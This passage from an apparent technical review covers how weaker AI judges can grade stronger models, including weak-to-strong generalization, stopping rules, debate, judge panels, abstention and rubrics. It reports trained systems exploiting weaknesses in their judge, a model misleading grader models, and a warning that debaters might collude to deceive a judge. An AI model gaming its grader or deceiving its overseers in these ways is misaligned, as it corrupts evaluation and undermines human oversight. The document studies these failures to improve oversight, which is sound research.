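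The strong model can do better than its supervisor because it doesn't copy every label. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 20% of contract clauses at random. A strong model that already knows a lot about contracts will learn the pattern in the correct labels, since the mistakes have none. But if the supervisor approves every clause with a missing exception, the mistakes also follow a pattern, and the strong model can learn it easily.

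*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a formula for this from earlier work by Charikar and colleagues:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is the difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that is small under favourable conditions. If the supervisor's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.12 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that reproduces the labels exactly has a misfit of zero and gains nothing. The formula depends on assumptions, such as the student being able to represent the correct answers, so disagreeing with the supervisor doesn't guarantee a gain.

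Later work has identified several conditions that matter:

- **The number of labels.** *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows in a simple mathematical model that a limited number of labelled examples can itself keep a student from copying its teacher exactly.
- **Misleading features.** *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines features that only happen to accompany the right answer, such as length. If the link between feature and answer is stronger in the supervisor's data than in the student's, or weaker, training can fail even with unlimited examples.
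- **Confident mistakes.** *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that confidently wrong labels do the most harm when the student's questions differ from those the supervisor knows. It proposes learning which labels to trust. *DC-W2S* (2026) also selects the more reliable labels, in order to train a judge of individual steps in biological reasoning.

Even when the method works, *Trust Functions* reports, the student usually remains worse than a model trained on correct labels.

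These results are consistent with the studies of overoptimisation because the training is different. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor usually labels a fixed set of examples once. In reinforcement learning, the judge keeps scoring new answers from the system, so the system can find answers the judge overrates and learn to produce more of them. A system is therefore more likely to surpass a weaker judge when the labels are fixed, the judge's errors have no simple pattern and training is short. Overoptimisation is more likely when the judge scores new answers for hundreds of steps and has a weakness that is easy to exploit.

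The same training run can produce real improvement early on and overoptimisation later. A developer can rely less on the judge by mixing in questions graded against answer keys. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study in which this mixture worked better than either kind of reward alone.

### Checking the system during training

One validation study can't cover answers the system hasn't yet learned to write, so a team has to repeat it as training goes on. The following procedure combines new expert grades with a second judge.

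1. Before training, set aside questions that the system will never train on. Have experts, the training judge and a second judge grade the system's answers to a sample of them.
2. Every 20 to 25 steps, have both judges grade the system's new answers to the set-aside questions.
3. At a few points fixed in advance, have experts grade new answers too, without knowing which stage of training they came from. Include some that the training judge scored highest.
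4. Stop if the second judge's score stays below its best for three checks in a row while the training judge's score keeps rising. Stop too if the experts' grades fall by more than their margin of error.
5. Go back to the version with the best scores from the second judge and the experts. Have experts grade a fresh sample of its answers, and measure the training judge's TPR and TNR again before using it to evaluate that version.

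In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the system's answers to HealthBench's harder questions. Claude cost 20 times as much per word, so using it for every training answer would have been expensive.

Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. If the decline was steady, the rule above would have stopped the run at about step 300 and returned to step 240. In science, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Scoring each step on a random part of the rubric reduced the fall but didn't prevent it.

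The rule depends on scores moving in opposite directions because a large gap between judges may only mean that one is stricter. As Yang and colleagues point out, a fixed difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. But the second judge's errors may also change as the system's answers change, so a team should confirm any divergence by reading some of the answers.

#### What the second judge misses

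The second judge can't reveal a mistake it shares with the training judge. Both scores rise together, and the stopping rule never triggers. This would have happened with the Llama system that misled gpt-oss-120b. Choosing a stronger model from another company as the second judge reduces this risk, but the Llama system also misled GPT-4.1. A person should therefore read a sample of answers at every check, even when all the scores are improving.

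A second judge that uses the same rubric will also miss whatever the rubric leaves out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, a second judge would have exposed the problem if it had sometimes ignored the rubric and compared new answers with the untrained system's answers.

#### What the experts miss

Experts can catch mistakes that both judges share, but they can't grade often enough to follow the whole run. At the earlier rate of five minutes per grade and $500 an hour, having one expert grade 100 answers at each of 30 checks would cost $125,000.

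Small samples can also miss small declines. If experts grade 200 answers at each of two times and about 80% are correct, the difference has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a fall like the one in science, but not the decline of about 3 points in medicine. Having experts compare old and new answers to the same questions would be more sensitive.

Experts may also miss wrong answers that training has made more persuasive, as Wen and colleagues found, so they need as much time to check the later answers as the first ones.

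#### What the stopping rule misses

The rule can stop a run only after the second judge's score has started to fall, and waiting for three low readings delays it further. Stopping at the first low reading would be quicker but would end many runs because of noise. If a team saves a copy of the system at every check, it can return to one from before the decline.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without a second judge. At each check, the system writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The team calculates the probability the system assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the system learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. The team stops training when the difference no longer shrinks.

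In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It is useful when a team can't afford a strong second judge. But it measures how well the system has learned the rubric, so it probably can't detect harm from a rubric that omits something important.

If a team retrains the judge during the run to keep up with the system, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath-V2, the training judge's score may rise because the judge changed rather than because the answers improved. The team should have the old and new judges grade the same saved answers, and should collect new expert grades before relying on the new judge.

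## Ways to make a weaker judge more reliable

A judge that does badly in validation may still be the best one available, especially if it grades a leading model. A team can try to improve it with more compute, tools, other models or expert help. The remedies below are ordered by how much expert work they need, starting with none. After any change, experts have to grade a fresh sample, because nobody has measured the changed judge's true positive rate (TPR) or true negative rate (TNR).

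### More reasoning and repeated attempts

Longer reasoning helps a judge that overlooks steps it could have checked. But in the tests described earlier, it helped the smallest model only a little, and judges that used it still caught fewer errors as the solver improved.

A team can also run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long reports and records of coding work that people had checked. Most of the improvement came within three to five votes.

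Voting moves the judge towards the verdict it gives most often. If the judge notices a flaw in 60% of attempts, a majority vote over five independent attempts will catch it 68% of the time, but if it notices the flaw in only 40% of attempts, the vote will catch it 32% of the time. Voting reduces occasional slips but makes the judge even more likely to miss flaws it usually misses.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how often repeated runs make the same mistakes. For small Qwen3 judges on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs, the errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 means the same errors every time, so extra runs add very little new information. For MiniMax judges, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71. With one, three and five votes, the smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of pairs. These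 accuracy figures are less useful than the correlation because the model is a poor test of voting. It is right less than half the time, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to 43%.

Rejecting an answer if any attempt finds a fault would catch more errors, but it would also reject more correct answers. If each independent attempt wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, five attempts together wrongly reject 23%. The team would then need a person or another model to check the reported faults, as DeepSeek did.

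### Tools such as running code

Models often make mistakes when they count or calculate in prose. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TIR-Judge, which writes a short Python program, runs it, reads the result and continues reasoning. In one example, the task was to write a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. An ordinary judge counted 23 Os in the first answer and 20 in the second, and marked both as failing. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 and 60, then found that the second answer wasn't all in capitals.

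The judge learns when to use code through reinforcement learning. A correct verdict gets a reward of 1 if the code runs without errors, the judge runs code no more than three times, and the output has the right format. Other correct verdicts get 0.1, and wrong ones get 0. For safety and general chat questions, the judge gets the full reward only if it uses no code.

The table gives accuracy on pairs of answers for Qwen3-8B, the model from which one version of TIR-Judge started.

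| Test | Without code | With code, untrained | TIR-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness (questions with checkable answers) | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 61.3 | 52.5 | 68.9 |
| CodeJudgeBench (programs) | 60.8 | 54.9 | 69.3 |
| JudgeBench (hard questions) | 67.5 | 65.9 | 72.0 |

Simply giving the model access to code didn't help and sometimes did harm. The last column combines the effects of code and training, so Xu and colleagues also trained a version without code on the same data. The version with code was more accurate on reasoning and instructions, while the version without it was slightly better on chat and safety.

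None of this is a controlled test of a judge weaker than the system it grades. GPT-4o wrote the JudgeBench answers, but as a judge it scores only 56.6 on that test, below Qwen3-8B before any further training. TIR-Judge was also trained partly on human-labelled pairs, so its gains don't all come from synthetic data.

In hard-to-verify work, code can check only part of an answer. If an answer prescribes 15 mg per kilogram for a 20 kg child and gives the total as 3,000 mg, a program will find that the total should be 300 mg. It won't show whether 15 mg per kilogram is the right rate for that drug and that child. A formal proof checker can check much more, but only after somebody has translated the proof into a formal language.

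### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that a judge that couldn't find a flaw alone will recognise it when an opponent points it out.

Debate's early successes mostly came from tests in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tried debate with weaker judges on mathematics, code and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that they found smaller gains over having one model argue its case alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) adds that debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly when the debaters had no extra information.

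*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests a simpler format. A strong model answers a question, and a second copy of it acts as a critic that may agree or disagree. A weaker judge reads both and decides whether the answer is correct. In the baseline, the strong model defends its answer without a critic. The last column below gives the change in the judge's macro F1.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Strong model solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
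|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

A simpler prompt halved the first gain to 7.3 points, which was still statistically significant. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is some of the clearest evidence that a weaker judge can improve, because in every pairing the judge was worse at the task than the system it graded.

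Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In a review of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. When it had a critic, it tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. A single critique was enough, since further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

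In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's, so a team could probably do about as well by using the critic as the judge. Debate is more useful when the team doesn't want a strong model to grade its own work unsupervised, because the critic has to give reasons that a separate judge can check. These reasons are easy to check for code and logic puzzles, but it is much less clear that a weak judge could check an objection to a contract or a diagnosis.

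Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue assigned sides over little-known facts about science and technology. Debate raised the accuracy of people without expertise from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real gain but only modestly above the 50% that guessing would score. Reading one model's case didn't help. Among AI judges using their own prior knowledge, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. The results may be mixed partly because one debater always had to defend a false claim, whereas the critics in the other study could agree.

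Weak judges may also be poor at telling good advice from bad. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the small model Qwen-2.5-7B was swayed as much by a weak adviser as by a strong one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

In their audit, Yang and colleagues had judges debate each other and found much larger gains, up to 31.7 points when the smallest judge debated a strong one. However, Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7%, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so Qwen3-4B may just have deferred to the stronger judge. The software also counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened.

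### Panels of judges

A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Three judges might each miss 30% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, the majority misses an answer when all three miss it or exactly two do:

0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.027 + 0.189 = 21.6%

If the judges all miss the same answers, the panel still misses 30%. Real panels fall between these two cases. The table shows the results for this example using measured error correlations. They were calculated with the statistical model that predicted the results of repeated votes to within 2 points in Yang and colleagues' audit, assuming that the measured correlations also hold for missed errors.

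| Correlation between judges' errors | Where researchers found it | Three judges miss | Nine judges miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent judges, for comparison | 21.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.21 | Five open models, each with two prompts | 25.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.39 | Nine models from seven families | 27.8% | 26.3% |
| 0.56 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 28.4% |
| 0.95 | Repeated runs of one small Qwen3 model | 30.0% | 30.0% |

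The figures of 0.21 and 0.56 come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and 0.39 from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Both convert the average correlation ρ between n judges into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 provide about 3.5 independent votes, and nine with a correlation of 0.39 provide 2.2. Adding more judges can't raise the total above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, and in Kohli's case that limit is about 2.6. The number of independent votes measures how much independent information the panel provides, not how accurate it is.

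Treating every vote as independent can also make a chance difference between two systems look real. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 answer pairs from one part of a benchmark. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of the samples when they counted each vote separately, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

#### Choosing the members

Better judges may share more of their errors. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the three leading models were right on 91% to 93% of RewardBench pairs, but all three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

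Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel was right on 91.5% of pairs, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a safety benchmark the larger panel did better, 71.3% to 68.0%. These tests used only 400 and 300 pairs, so the differences may be due to chance, and the tests don't show that weak judges are worth adding for variety alone.

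A panel can also do worse than its best member. Kohli's nine judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and on one dataset the panel scored 77.7% while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2%. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli counted any departure from the majority of 100 people as a mistake. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still beat every individual judge. A team should therefore use its expert grades to compare the panel with its best member.

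Evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies helps. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. For leading models, Hossain and colleagues found nearly equal correlations of 0.40 within Google's Gemini family and 0.42 across companies.

Specific questions may reduce shared errors more. When Peng and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check one criterion at a time, their errors overlapped by only 16% to 21%. If that is the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, the correlation between their errors is about 0.2 to 0.25.

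#### Weighting the votes

Giving better judges more weight can't correct a mistake they all make. Standard weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panels and independent voting, even with the correct answers available. Weaver (2025) estimates the accuracy of weak verifiers largely from how they agree and disagree, so it needs few labels. But agreement on a shared mistake looks the same as agreement on the truth, and shared mistakes matter most when the evaluated system is stronger than the whole panel.

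Expert grades provide better information. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor for each judge on human scores, using text features such as length, complexity and topic. For each new answer, the method picks the judges most likely to agree with people and weights their scores by that likelihood. It matched human rankings of summaries and search-based answers significantly better than any single judge or fixed panel. The predictors might need retraining for a new system because its errors may appear in different kinds of text.

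Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples to choose among four voting rules. They selected an ordinary majority vote for all eight sets of factual claims they tried, so a team with few expert grades could reasonably start with that rule. These panel studies all used fixed benchmarks and datasets, so they are only indirect evidence of how well weaker judges would catch one strong system's errors.

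### Abstaining and sending doubtful answers to an expert

A judge can also abstain when its confidence is low, so that an expert grades the answer instead. The cutoff is hard to choose, but the team can have experts grade a sample first and find the confidence level above which few of the judge's verdicts are wrong.

Jung and colleagues' Trust-or-Escalate (2024) uses one model's confidence to decide when people should review an item, and Kohli notes that it has a mathematical guarantee. For factual questions, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a step in which the judge looks up evidence when its confidence is low. If its confidence is still low afterward, it sends the answer to a person. The method guarantees a limit on the error rate among the verdicts the judge keeps.

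For example, a system might give 800 correct and 200 wrong answers, which the judge sorts as follows.

| | Confidently accepts | Confidently rejects | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 60 | 60 |

If the judge guessed on the 150 unsure cases and got half right, it would make 165 mistakes in all, with a TNR of 45%. If experts grade those cases correctly instead, the mistakes fall to 90 and the TNR rises to 60%. Experts do 15% of the grading, but they never see the 80 wrong answers that the judge confidently accepted.

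A strong system's errors are likely to be in that group because they tend to be coherent and easy to accept. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin and colleagues found that judges accepted too many answers, most of all on work that was hardest to verify. The judges' acceptance rate was 1 to 7 percentage points too high on school mathematics and 23 to 36 points too high on writing tasks. Those judges were generally stronger than the systems they graded, so a weaker judge may do worse.

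A guarantee of this kind can hold for a weak judge too, as long as the calibration sample resembles the answers it will grade, though the judge will abstain more often. But if a system is right 95% of the time, a judge that confidently accepts every answer would meet a 10% error limit without catching any of the system's mistakes. Experts should therefore also grade a random sample of the confident acceptances.

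Disagreement within a panel may also signal doubt, but unanimity is weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong.

### Reference answers

A reference answer supplies knowledge that the judge lacks. An expert takes longer to write a good answer than to grade one, but the team can reuse the answer for every system that answers the same question. The judges in Ospanov and colleagues' olympiad test did better with a reference answer. The AI judge in the Zurich law exams also did well enough with one to match experts, although it was weaker than one of the systems it graded.

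The judge still has to apply the reference correctly. In the Polish study *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, GPT-4o received the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis. Its marks for style were close to the examiners', but it gave much more credit than they did for legal content and missed many of the weaknesses they found.

Errors in the reference answers matter most when the system being graded is strong. If the reference answers are wrong on 10% of questions and the judge follows them exactly, a system that gets 90 of 100 questions right will have about 9 correct answers rejected, along with nearly all of its 10 wrong ones. Almost half of the judge's rejections are then mistakes. For a system that is right only half the time, about one rejection in eleven is a mistake. These figures assume that the reference's errors are unrelated to the system's. If the same model wrote both the reference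 answers and the answers being graded, the judge may accept errors that the two share.

A judge can write its own reference without an expert, but Lin and colleagues' results showed that this doesn't help a judge that gets too many of the questions wrong. A team that uses model-written references should have an expert check them first, starting with the ones that lead to a rejection.

### Expert-written rubrics

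With an expert's rubric, the judge only has to check whether an answer meets each criterion. Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench to measure how reliably judges do this. It has 2,458 cases, each with one criterion and a human verdict on whether a model's output meets it. The outputs are research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens and records of coding work averaging about 49,000. Two groups of people each labelled every case, agreeing on 90.4% before settling the rest.

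The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the 18 judges.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

Qwen3.5-9B came within 4 points of GPT-5.4, a far larger model, on research reports. This is encouraging for weaker judges, because many of these outputs came from models that are almost certainly stronger than Qwen3.5-9B, such as Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. Qwen3.5-9B was 18 points behind GPT-5.4 on coding records, probably because the evidence for one criterion can be scattered across a very long record. Llama-3.1-8B was close to guessing on the reports, so a rubric can't make up for a judge too weak to apply it.

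Judges mainly erred by giving full credit when an output met only part of a criterion, or by adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, so judges may make more mistakes with real rubrics. Criteria in law and medicine also often require judgement, such as deciding whether a clause is "reasonable".

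Small changes to the procedure had large effects on judges' scores on coding records. Asking for explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered the stronger Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These tests used only a fifth of the cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a team should try several prompts on its own graded answers. Every judge tested also did worse on coding records when asked to check four or five criteria in a single request, often by more than 10 points, so the team should have its judge check one criterion at a time.

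A judge's errors compound when an answer must meet every essential criterion. Suppose there are five criteria, and the judge is right 90% of the time on each, independently. An answer that meets all five passes only 59% of the time, while one that misses a single criterion passes 7% of the time. This strictness could suit a safety check if an expert reviews the rejected answers, but it would greatly understate how often the system is right.

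A rubric also can't help with a fault that no criterion mentions, as the planted errors in HealthBench answers showed.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | What it leaves untouched | Tested with a judge weaker than the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning and repeated attempts | Missed steps | Missing knowledge and flaws the judge usually overlooks | Yes, and the judge still caught fewer of the stronger systems' errors |
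| Running code | Missed steps in counting and calculation | Omissions and wrong assumptions | No controlled test |
| Debate, or a single critique | Missed steps and overconfident acceptance | Errors that the critic shares with the system | Yes, helped in three of five pairings on code and logic |
| A panel | Individual judges' missed steps | Shared errors | Only indirect evidence |
| Abstaining | Overconfidence, by setting a tested threshold | Wrong answers accepted with high confidence | Guarantees can hold, but a weaker judge will abstain more |
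| An expert's reference answer | Missing knowledge and errors the judge shares with the system | Mistakes in the reference and poor use of it | Some evidence, from law exams |
| An expert's rubric | Missing knowledge and missed steps | Faults that no criterion lists | Yes, good results on reports and weaker ones on long coding records |
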